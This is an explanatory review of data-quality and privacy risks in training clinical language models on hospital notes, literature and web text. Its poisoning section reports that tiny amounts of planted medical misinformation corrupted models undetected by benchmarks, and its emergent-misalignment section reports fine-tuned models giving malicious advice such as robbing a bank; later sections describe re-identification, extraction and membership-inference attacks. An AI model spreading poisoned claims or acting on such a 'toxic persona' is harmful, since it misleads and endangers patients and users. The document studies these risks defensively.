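Clinicians often start a note by pasting in the previous one, a practice called copy-forward, or by loading a template of standard phrases. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplication came from the same author's earlier notes and the rest from other people's.

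Other estimates differ, partly because researchers define repetition differently. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* counts words as redundant if they appear in the same order in the author's previous note on the same patient. By this measure, median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, according to *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026). The same paper cites a study of 23,630 inpatient notes in which clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and taken 36% from templates. In a study of 2.3 million inpatient notes, copied text made up only 19% of the content, according to *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (Weng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

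Copying also preserves statements that are no longer true. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* gives the example of physical examinations and symptom lists, which clinicians can paste in whole even though they may change between visits. Suppose the woman on apixaban goes from 57 kg to 64 kg, but her doctor keeps pasting in "Wt 57 kg". At 64 kg she meets only one of the three criteria for the lower dose, so she should take 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg. A model trained on these notes would learn from a wrong dose that the recorded weight appears to justify.

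A doctor may write a correction only once. If a specialist decides that a woman's old stroke-like episode was really a migraine, one note will contain the correction and ten earlier ones will still read "h/o TIA" (history of transient ischemic attack).

Diagnosis codes also contain errors. When a patient leaves an American hospital with a diagnosis that doctors still call "probable" or "suspected", coders must generally record it as if it were confirmed. Hospitals also have a financial reason to list every condition that raises the payment. A model fine-tuned on these codes learns these billing practices as well as medical information.

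Clinical notes can contain judgments about patients. If a patient skips evening apixaban tablets because of the price, the doctor might write "noncompliant" or "can't afford apixaban". The first description blames the patient and leaves out the cause. If doctors use words like "noncompliant" more often for some groups of patients, a model may learn the association as though it were clinical information.

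### What repetition does to a model

Cahoon and colleagues built software called TRACE that deletes templated passages and keeps only the first copy of pasted ones. It removed 47.3% of the text from the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients. They then tested models on other groups of patients, with and without the repeated text, and the results barely changed. Average F1 for extracting facts rose by 0.004 for liver transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for obstetric patients. AUROC for predicting readmission went from 0.802 to 0.803 at Stanford and from 0.712 to 0.708 on MIMIC-III, where TRACE had no log of pasting and removed only 12% of the text.

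Much of a chart can therefore be left out of the input, but leaving it out didn't make the models more accurate. The experiment changed the models' input but left their pretraining data the same.

Weng and colleagues used records of MIMIC-III patients on ventilators to train software that recommends ventilator settings. Splitting each note into old and new sentences gave better estimated results than using the notes whole. The software still received the old sentences as a separate input, so the benefit may have come from marking which sentences were new. The estimates also come from past records, not from treating patients.

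In *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) tested training more directly, using machine-written text. The text came from software that extracted facts from 167,034 published patient descriptions. The software pasted the source text into record after record, so 79.4% of the corpus's 2.51 billion tokens were redundant. They continued pretraining a clinical model on this corpus and, separately, on a deduplicated version, using the same amount of text each time. Deduplication raised the F1 score for recognizing disease names from 0.672 to 0.701 on one test and from 0.603 to 0.617 on another. They had expected rare diseases to benefit most, but found no reliable effect.

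This is good evidence that repetition wastes training. But the software reproduced each description about 43 times on average, so deduplicating ordinary hospital notes might help less. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorize text, which is a privacy risk.

### Notes drafted by software

Ambient scribes are a new source of errors, including gaps like those the Toronto doctors noticed in their drafts. Once a doctor signs a draft, it becomes part of the record, and clinicians can copy its text into later notes.

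Researchers have also measured the style of machine-written clinical text. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* compared notes that physicians and language models wrote about the same psychiatric cases. The models' notes had more sentences, a less varied vocabulary and more repetition. Lazem and Teahan's corpus included one machine-written summary per patient. These summaries contained almost no exact duplicates, but standard compression software shrank them by 81% because the model had reused phrasing and structure across patients. Neither study counted medical errors or used notes drafted from recorded visits.

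The effects of training models on notes drafted by AI scribes are still conjecture. A model might learn a scribe's omissions as if they were doctors' habits, and a scribe built on that model could then spread them to more notes. Doctors' corrections might prevent this. A proper test would be to train matched models on notes from before and after a hospital adopted scribes, then check both models' output against recordings.

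Hospitals could make that test possible by labeling machine-drafted passages now. Cahoon and colleagues report that many hospital databases have logged the sources of pasted text since at least 2012. But the log they used identifies only the source document, so TRACE must identify which words came from it. A log of scribe drafts would be more useful if it kept the original draft.

### Retracted and outdated papers

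When a journal retracts a paper, copies remain in any corpus that already included it. Developers are unlikely to detect the problem from exam scores, since filtering out retracted and weaker papers barely changed Meditron's scores.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, their explanations were often wrong. They wrongly described unretracted papers as retracted in about 0.1% of answers.

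Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an earlier experiment in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 retracted or questioned papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned that the paper had been retracted or questioned, and some also presented retracted findings as true.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, gave three chatbots the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. The questions were designed to lead to those papers, so citing one was a mistake only if the chatbot didn't warn the user that it had been retracted. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and gave no warning in more than a third of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and gave no warning in just over half. DeepSeek avoided the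 retracted papers mainly by inventing references, which it did in 82 answers.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The tools specialized for searching the literature did worst. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight papers, while three tools marketed for research did not do so for any paper. The researchers could not tell whether the errors came from retrieving the papers or from the models' reasoning, so the results are little evidence about training text. They are also limited to tools from mid-2025.

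Outdated papers are a larger problem than retracted ones, because most were correct by the standards of their time and no journal will withdraw them. For example, older guidelines offered aspirin to some patients with atrial fibrillation to prevent strokes, but current ones advise against using it in place of an anticoagulant. A corpus of papers from several decades contains both recommendations. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) presents a test for outdated medical knowledge that models have memorized.

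### False claims on the web and in website replies

General models learn much of their medicine from web pages, which nobody has reviewed. Besides studying shorthand, Jia and colleagues looked at 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. For each one, they sampled up to 100 web documents in which the two key terms appeared close together. GPT-4o judged whether each document supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. The support ratio is:

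R = supporting documents / (supporting + opposing documents)

If 30 documents support a claim, 20 oppose it and 50 do neither, R is 60%. These are some of the results for the Dolma corpus:

| Claim | Support ratio | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy works for arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoridated water increases cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy, an alternative regimen, treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
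| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The supporting documents came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from research papers.

Jia and colleagues then asked four general models about each claim in two ways. When asked whether there was any evidence for a claim, the models denied the claim in 85% of answers and supported it in 10%. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", denials fell to 54% and support rose to 31%. Medically adapted models were no safer overall, supporting the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to leading ones. With 12 claims and four general models, 10% is about five answers, so small differences mean little.

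The support ratio seemed to matter more than the number of documents. None of the three models with public training corpora generated a denial of the claims about magnets or fluoride, which had the highest ratios, although far more pages support the claim about autism. If this pattern holds, adding accurate pages on neglected subjects could help as much as deleting false ones. But the evidence is weak because it comes from only three small, old models.

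Doctors write the replies on consultation websites, which makes the text look more authoritative, but the replies can also be wrong, like the iCliniq doctor's rule about brain tumor headaches. Patients' messages can contain false beliefs too. Developers can avoid training a model to produce those beliefs by calculating the loss only on the doctor's reply, but the model is still trained on any errors in that reply.

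### How little false text can do harm

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues deliberately added medical misinformation to a training corpus. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens increased harmful completions, by 4.8% according to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, where the team worked, reports that the most popular open benchmarks could not identify the corrupted models.

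So little text probably had an effect because most of a corpus is unrelated to any particular treatment. A tiny share of the corpus can be a large share of the training text about one drug, which would also fit Jia and colleagues' finding about support ratios. The experiment used deliberate falsehoods, so it does not show that scattered mistakes in hospital notes would do the same damage.

As a defense, the team checked models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that about one in five of the passages it flagged was flagged by mistake. Harmful passages would probably be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would be mistaken. The check leaves the model unchanged, and someone has to keep the database up to date.

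### Bad advice and behavior outside medicine

Training on wrong medical answers can teach a model wrong medicine and also make it give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, with correct and incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one field at a time. Copies trained on incorrect answers showed this effect, but those trained on correct answers did not. For example, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

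To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about two million components. One component, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them. The model may therefore have learned to play a harmful character instead of learning a set of wrong facts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) links misalignment to training a model to contradict what it has already learned. If that is the main cause, errors that don't conflict with that earlier learning might cause less misalignment, though the model would still learn them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the explanation as still contested.

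Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect in a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code, fully suppressing its misbehavior by training it on 200 harmless examples. Mixing ordinary text into the harmful training data can help too. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), two small models trained on equal parts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat showed negligible misalignment. But *Knowingly Wrong* cites 2026 work in which models given either remedy passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data. Developers who use either remedy on a medical model should therefore test it on medical prompts as well.

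Removing some of the bad examples may achieve little. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on wrong advice about cars, careers and education. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, caused as much misalignment as training on the full set. With the career advice, deleting a random fifth of the examples changed almost nothing, and deleting the most influential fifth reduced misaligned answers only from 45% to 40%.

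Most of these experiments used datasets of mostly or entirely wrong answers, which no hospital would choose. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. Ordinary errors in notes are therefore more likely to make a model inaccurate than malicious. The risk of misalignment is greater with small fine-tuning sets of questions and answers, especially if another model wrote them and nobody checked them.

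### Checks and their costs

Deduplication is the easiest check because software can do it. Two physicians reviewed samples of the text that TRACE flagged and judged that clinicians had typed at most 6.6% of it. Keeping one copy of each sentence stops ten copies of an error from outnumbering one correction, but it doesn't show which is right. It also loses information, since the patient is probably still taking a drug that appears in every note. Reworded copies can survive, a weakness that *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also notes in general web corpora.

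*Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) describes a Hebrew model whose developers instead collected records from emergency rooms and internal medicine departments, where staff copied less text. As a result, the corpus contains fewer notes from the clinics that patients visit repeatedly, where doctors manage most long-term illness.

Dating each document also takes little effort, and lets developers drop old guidelines or put the year at the start of the text. But a strict cutoff would discard much that is still true, and developers cannot tell from a date alone which advice has changed.

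Matching papers against a retraction list also takes little effort, but it misses reviews and guidelines that repeat the retracted result, and developers have to retrain a model to account for later retractions. Labels in the text may help a model recognize retracted papers when it is used. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and models given the full text recognized the retraction in eight of nine cases.

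Language models cannot yet replace expert review of papers. When Thelwall asked the same three models to find clear errors in articles from the journal *Healthcare*, the models reported errors in 86% to 99% of the articles for which they gave a usable answer. A manual check of some of these reports found that many were wrong or trivial.

Clinician review is the slowest check. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset* recommends removing every harmful example, but at one minute per exchange, a clinician would need about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work, to read the roughly 100,000 exchanges in HealthCareMagic-100k. Checking a random sample is faster but can miss rare errors. If clinicians read 300 exchanges and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, a thousand times the share of false text that did harm in Alber and colleagues'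 experiment. Full review is more realistic for small fine-tuning sets. At the same pace, the 5,500 examples that Ferrazzi and colleagues used for each of their Italian models would take about 92 hours.

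## Whether patients can be identified from the text or the model

Training on notes creates two privacy risks. Someone who obtains the corpus may work out which patient a note describes, and someone who can only query the trained model may be able to extract information from the notes.

### Two legal routes to de-identification

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts the sharing of identifiable health records but allows hospitals to share de-identified ones. It accepts two methods of de-identification.

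The first, Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and record numbers. John D. Cook's *Safe Harbor ain’t gonna cut it* (2020) quotes the rule on dates, which lets a record keep only the year of a birth, admission or discharge and merges all ages over 89 into one category. Locations can be no more specific than the first three digits of a zip code, according to *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018). The list ends with a catch-all for any other unique number, characteristic or code. Epstein Becker Green's *Erosion of Anonymity* adds that the hospital must not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

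Under the second method, Expert Determination, a qualified person certifies that the risk of re-identification is very small, given who will receive the data and what else they could combine it with. An expert may therefore allow details that Safe Harbor prohibits, such as exact dates. The 2018 survey notes that Safe Harbor reduces a hospital's legal risk because it is set by law, but that it can remove information researchers need. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, quotes the US health department as saying that data de-identified by either method "retains some risk of identification".

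Safe Harbor would remove the name, birth date and visit date from the top of the note about the woman on apixaban. It would leave the text below unchanged, because her age, 81, is under the cutoff of 90 and the text contains nothing else on Safe Harbor's list of identifiers.

### How software finds names and dates

Hospitals use software to find identifying details in notes because there are millions of notes, too many to read by hand. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested a free tool that combines the main techniques. Patterns catch items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers. Lists from the US census catch common names and places. A tagger, a small model trained on notes with the identifiers marked, labels words by their context. Finally, a general language model running on a local computer lists anything in the note that could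 identify the patient.

On one set of nursing notes, patterns alone found 26% of identifiers, the tagger 87% and the language model 96%. The tagger and the language model together found 98.7%, mainly because the tagger caught place names that the language model missed. The census lists added almost nothing to the language model's results and flagged many ordinary words, so Burkin left them out.

In the final test, on other nursing notes, the most thorough combination missed 10 of 889 identifiers, or 1.1%. But it also removed ordinary text, and only about 54% of the passages it removed were identifiers. A more selective version found 96.5% of identifiers, and 83% of its removals were correct. On discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, where invented details had replaced the blanks left by earlier de-identification, the thorough version found 95.3%. Nearly all the identifiers it missed were names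 in contexts that Burkin's own rules could not classify.

Even a very high detection rate leaves many notes with an identifier in them. Suppose software catches 99% of identifiers and a note contains 20. If the misses are independent, the share of notes that keep at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

The discharge summaries in Burkin's test had about 59 identifiers each, which would raise the share to 45%. Misses are not independent, though, because software that doesn't recognize an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears in a note. Fewer notes would therefore contain a leak, but those notes would tend to contain several, and people with unusual names would face more of the risk. A missed clinic name also matters much less than a missed surname.

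Some tools replace identifiers with realistic fake ones instead of blanks, so readers can't easily tell a real name the software missed from the invented names around it.

Software can also miss identifiers written in local shorthand. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested how well software found identifiers in 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. TiDE, a purpose-built system from Stanford, found 75.9% of them, although the researchers had turned off its usual check against each patient's known details. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, found 96.0%. Many of the identifiers it missed were ones only local staff would recognize, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When the researchers listed these categories in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed.

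The human annotators also missed some identifiers. The models flagged 414 items that the annotators had left unmarked, and an expert who checked 49 of them judged all 49 to be real identifiers. In the ten notes with the most disagreement, corrections raised the count from 1,531 to 1,758, so the annotators had originally missed at least 13% of the identifiers in those notes. These were the worst cases, but the result suggests that published detection rates are somewhat unreliable, because they are calculated as if human annotation were complete.

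*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that language models may also change clinically relevant facts while removing identifiers. The risk is higher when the model rewrites the whole note, as in Palacios and colleagues' tests. Burkin's tool avoids this by having the model only list the identifiers, which ordinary software then finds and replaces.

### Identifying patients from what remains

A note with all 18 identifiers removed would still describe a person. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the NYU group behind NYUTron and Lang1, make this argument in *Paradox of De-identification*, pointing out that a patient's diagnoses and habits depend partly on who she is and where she lives. In their example, the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. Even without a birth date or zip code, a reader can infer from the note that she is a woman of childbearing age, probably from an affluent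 area.

They tested the idea on 222,949 notes from 170,283 NYU patients:

1. Standard software removed the identifiers.
2. The team fine-tuned a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note.
3. For patients the model had not trained on, the team used its predictions to narrow down a list of patients, then picked one of the matches at random.

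With identifiers removed from the notes, the model predicted the patient's borough with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.828 from the original notes and 0.586 from the diagnosis alone. Removing identifiers therefore took away little of the information about where patients lived. In the best setting, the final pick was the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for guessing the most common value of each fact.

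Even with the 37-fold increase, an attacker who named a patient for each of 1,000 notes would be right about three times and would not know which three. The attack also requires notes already labeled with the six facts and a complete list of the hospital's patients. The list in the experiment was probably short. Always guessing the same group has about a one-in-N chance of naming the right patient from a list of N people, so a baseline of 0.0091% implies a list of roughly 11,000 people, close to the 17,000 or so patients in the test. A list of millions would make each group of matches much larger and the success rate much lower.

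Jiang and colleagues argue that the real risk could be higher, because an attacker could search the web or social media instead of picking at random. Palacios and colleagues describe an older case that supports this, involving hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no names or addresses but did list the hospital, diagnosis and doctor. By comparing the data with news reports, researchers uniquely matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records. These people had been in the news, so they were easier to find than most. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, also reported a higher rate for clinical notes. They used a language model to re-identify 9% of notes from a New York hospital system, even after the best of three tools had masked every identifier it found. The experiments used different attacks and patients, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

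*TIDE 2.0* (2026) presents de-identification software that replaces identifiers with invented ones. The paper says that this does not by itself prevent re-identification from details such as age, date and location, and it doesn't claim that the output meets the Safe Harbor standard.

For most patients, the risk of being identified from a de-identified corpus appears to be small. It is much greater for someone with a rare disease or a widely reported accident, and for anyone whose attacker already knows some details of the case. Jiang and colleagues want access rules that become stricter as this risk rises, and they want hospitals to tell patients that de-identification reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

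### What a trained model discloses

Early tests of trained models were reassuring. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, put invented names into the blanks in MIMIC-III and trained versions of BERT on the result. They gave each model a patient's name and checked whether it ranked that patient's conditions above others. For diagnosis codes, the basic version had an AUROC of 0.614. Ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the name, scored 0.926.

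Adding the patient's name to every sentence hardly helped. Even a model trained only on sentences that paired names with conditions did worse than the ranking by frequency. But BERT was a small model built to fill in blanks, and only about a tenth of the notes mentioned the patient's name. Lehman and colleagues also tried an attack based on generating text, with mixed results, and warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed.

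The most informative recent test used a newer kind of model and real names. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (June 2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B with three passes over 378,035 identifiable notes. The notes, about a billion tokens, described 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices in 44 states.

Earlier tests often assumed that an attacker already had the beginning of a note. Ronaghi and colleagues instead considered what different people might know about a patient. An acquaintance might know her age, job and number of children, and a pharmacist might also know some of her medications. Someone who saw an appointment reminder could know her name, birth date, doctor, clinic and the date of her last visit. The daughter who used to drive the woman on apixaban to her blood tests would probably know all of these.

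At each level of knowledge, the model generated a note about the patient. The researchers measured how much of the note matched her real notes word for word, counting only runs of at least 30 tokens. They also checked whether the generated note revealed any of six sensitive facts: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV or an abortion.

A model may answer correctly about a patient by inferring the answer from her age and sex, without having memorized her record. For each sensitive fact, the team therefore assembled 400 patients in four groups of 100, similar in age, sex and number of notes. Two groups came from the training corpus and two did not, and one group in each pair had the diagnosis. If the model is equally accurate on patients outside the training corpus, it is inferring the answers. Any additional accuracy on training patients is evidence of memorization.

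| What the attacker knows | Mean AUROC, all six | Abortion | HIV | Mean advantage over patients not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Appointment details, including name | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.223 |

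Given only public facts, the model did no better than chance. Given appointment details, it had a mean AUROC of 0.74 for patients in the training corpus and about 0.52 for other patients, so nearly all of its success came from training on the patients' own notes. The evidence for HIV is a little weaker because the ratio of men to women differed noticeably between HIV patients inside and outside the corpus.

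Appointment details also led the model to reproduce training text. Of the notes it generated, 95.9% contained at least one passage copied from the patient's real notes, and these generated notes copied from an average of 2.8 different real notes. Details of one visit were therefore enough to extract text from notes on other visits. Also giving the model part of the latest note raised the copied share of its output to 85.6%, but did not improve its mean accuracy on the six diagnoses.

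Much of the copied text was harmless. With appointment details, 36% of the memorized tokens came from templates, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient didn't have, and 45% of the memorized passages also appeared in other patients' notes. Counting every copied passage as a breach would therefore exaggerate the danger.

The AUROCs also need careful interpretation because they cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, only about a third of notes did so for abortion and for HIV. When the model was given appointment details and attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time. But about half of the test patients had had one, compared with 7.8% of the training corpus. At that lower rate, the same model would be right only about 80% of the time. This is still accurate enough to do serious harm, and a false claim could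 also hurt a patient.

The experiment's results are closer to an upper bound on the risk than to the typical risk. The notes kept their names and dates, which developers normally remove. The researchers chose only patients with at least one of the six sensitive facts, so that any leak would involve someone it could hurt. They also tested the model right after continued pretraining, without the later training that might discourage a chat model from reproducing notes. Other models could still carry a higher risk, because a larger model could memorize more and chat training might make a model more willing to answer questions about a patient. The experiment shows that a model can disclose this information, but it did not measure how often hospital models do.

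### Working out who was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has some or all of a patient's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. A match may reveal little if the model was trained on a hospital's general patients, but it reveals the diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic.

The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. In June 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab reported a study of such attacks, which is Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published in *Nature*. The team used seven datasets of medical images, heart tracings and coded health records. For each one, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models had trained on any given record and 100 had not. They then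 calculated how well an attacker could distinguish the two groups from their confidence in that record:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence, on a transformed scale, among models trained on the record. The other two symbols are the same quantities for models not trained on it. Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution.

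Suppose both standard deviations are 0.5. If the mean confidence for one patient is 2.0 with the record and 1.0 without it, the AUROC for that patient is 0.92. If the means for another patient are 1.05 and 1.00, the AUROC is 0.53. In a dataset with one patient of the first kind for every 99 of the second, the average AUROC is still 0.53, so an audit that reports only the average would miss the patient at serious risk.

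Knolle and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Average results were often close to chance, but the attack was almost perfect for a few patients. Larger models exposed more people. In a set of skin images, the share of patients for whom the attack reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest model to about one in ten with the largest. Patients from small groups were often at higher risk. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency-department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common as in the whole dataset.

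The attack still worked on some patients when the attacker had only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ ставит диагнозы, а заодно сдаёт пациентов*, for SecurityLab, that the researchers' datasets were already anonymized, but that anonymization does not protect patients if the attacker has the record or part of it.

These models assigned diagnoses or predicted admissions, and none was a language model. Knolle and colleagues expect that the attack would need little change to work on models that generate text, but training 200 large language models would be extremely expensive. Their results therefore give reason to distrust average figures for clinical language models, but do not measure the risk in those models.

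### Defenses and what they cost

De-identifying notes before training is the obvious first step. In Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment, the model leaked far more when the attacker supplied a name, birth date and visit details, which de-identification aims to remove from the training text. Removing these details would make it harder for an attacker to request a particular patient's notes. But nobody has repeated this experiment on de-identified notes, and the researchers caution that occupation, family relationships and a long medical history could still identify a person.

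Deduplication should reduce memorization by removing text that clinicians copied forward. It takes little effort and is worth doing, but it cannot guarantee that a model won't memorize patient details. Of the memorized passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. The other 62.5% appeared in only one, so removing copies would not have removed them, although the model still trained on them three times because it made three passes through the corpus. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a 2026 review, describes rare and unique sequences as especially vulnerable to extraction.

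Differential privacy does offer one. It limits how much any one person's data can change the trained model. Take two corpora, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular patient. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0, each patient's notes have essentially no effect on the model, so it cannot learn from anyone.

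The usual method of differentially private training limits how much each example can contribute to an update of the model's weights, then adds random noise to the combined update. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that this works best when each update combines a very large number of examples, because the noise then matters less.

If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the corpus, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. This limit is 73% for ε = 1, 98% for ε = 4 and 99.8% for ε = 6. At the higher values, the formal guarantee still allows the attacker to become nearly certain, though real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

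Even this weaker protection can greatly reduce a model's performance. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared four ways of training a 1-billion-parameter model to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. At ε of 4 and 6, the best method first trained a model with differential privacy and then had a second model learn from it. This did better than training directly with noise or on machine-written notes from a private model, but recovered at most 63% of the performance of ordinary training. Membership inference had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, but Knolle and colleagues' findings suggest that this average could hide a few exposed patients.

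How much differentially private training reduces performance depends on the task and the method. *PrivMedChat* (2026) reports only a modest loss for a medical chatbot trained on dialogue, and later training on preferred answers recovered much of that loss. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts the noise during training. At the very strict privacy setting of ε = 0.5, this reduced mean perplexity (lower is better) from 2.138 to 1.487. The benefit was about half as large at ε = 8 because there was less noise.

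The guarantee also depends on whether it protects a note or a patient. Patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' corpus had an average of 14 notes each. If training protects each note separately at ε = 1, the basic guarantee for someone with 14 notes weakens to ε = 14, which offers practically no protection. In Knolle and colleagues' tests with ε = 1 for each record, the attack on some patients succeeded more often than the guarantee for a single record would allow. They recommend applying differential privacy to each patient's records as a whole, which generally requires more noise.

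This protection conflicts with one of the best reasons for training on notes, which is that they may help with rare diseases. A method that limits what a model can learn from any one patient also limits what it can learn about a disease that only five patients have. Knolle and colleagues expect a trade-off between privacy and performance, especially for rare diseases, although they cite studies in which strong protection reduced accuracy only slightly.

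Restricting access avoids this loss. A hospital can keep the model on its own computers, withhold its weights and probabilities, and record who asks what. The Technical University of Munich (2026) reports that Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access control and testing the risk to individual patients before a model is released. Federated learning, which trains a model across several hospitals without moving the notes, is no substitute. It protects the notes during training, but these attacks target the finished model.

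A hospital's record system can prevent a billing clerk from opening a patient's psychiatric notes, but a model trained on everyone's notes has no such barrier. The clerk also already has the appointment details that worked best in Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment. Retrieval avoids this problem if the software gives the model only records that the user is allowed to open. A hospital that still wants to train on notes could limit each model to staff who already have access to every record in its corpus, but that would exclude most of the intended users.

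## Whether machine-written text can replace patient text

Synthetic text consists of notes or dialogues that a language model writes to stand in for real ones. It could avoid much of the privacy problem because its patients do not exist, and developers can also share it. Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model Built on Synthetic Clinical Notes*, trained Asclepius on synthetic notes and another version, Asclepius-R, on real discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. They made Asclepius and its training notes public. MIMIC's restrictions extend to anything derived from its notes, so Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Asclepius-R*, released that version only to users with approved credentials.

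Synthetic text is also cheap. Generating 158,000 notes, each with a question and answer, cost about $1,000. Developers can choose any disease, and could generate notes for 500 patients with a condition that a hospital has treated twice.

### Notes written from case reports

Kweon and colleagues started with published case reports, which cover much the same ground as a discharge summary but in continuous, edited prose. Their recipe had four steps:

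1. They took 158,000 patient descriptions from case reports in PubMed Central.
2. GPT-3.5 rewrote each one as a discharge summary. The prompt asked for unexplained abbreviations and minor grammatical errors, and prohibited any clinical detail missing from the case report.
3. GPT-3.5 wrote a question about each note, such as a request to summarize it or expand an abbreviation, and then answered it in a separate step.
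4. The team continued the pretraining of Meta's LLaMA on the notes, then fine-tuned it on the questions and answers.

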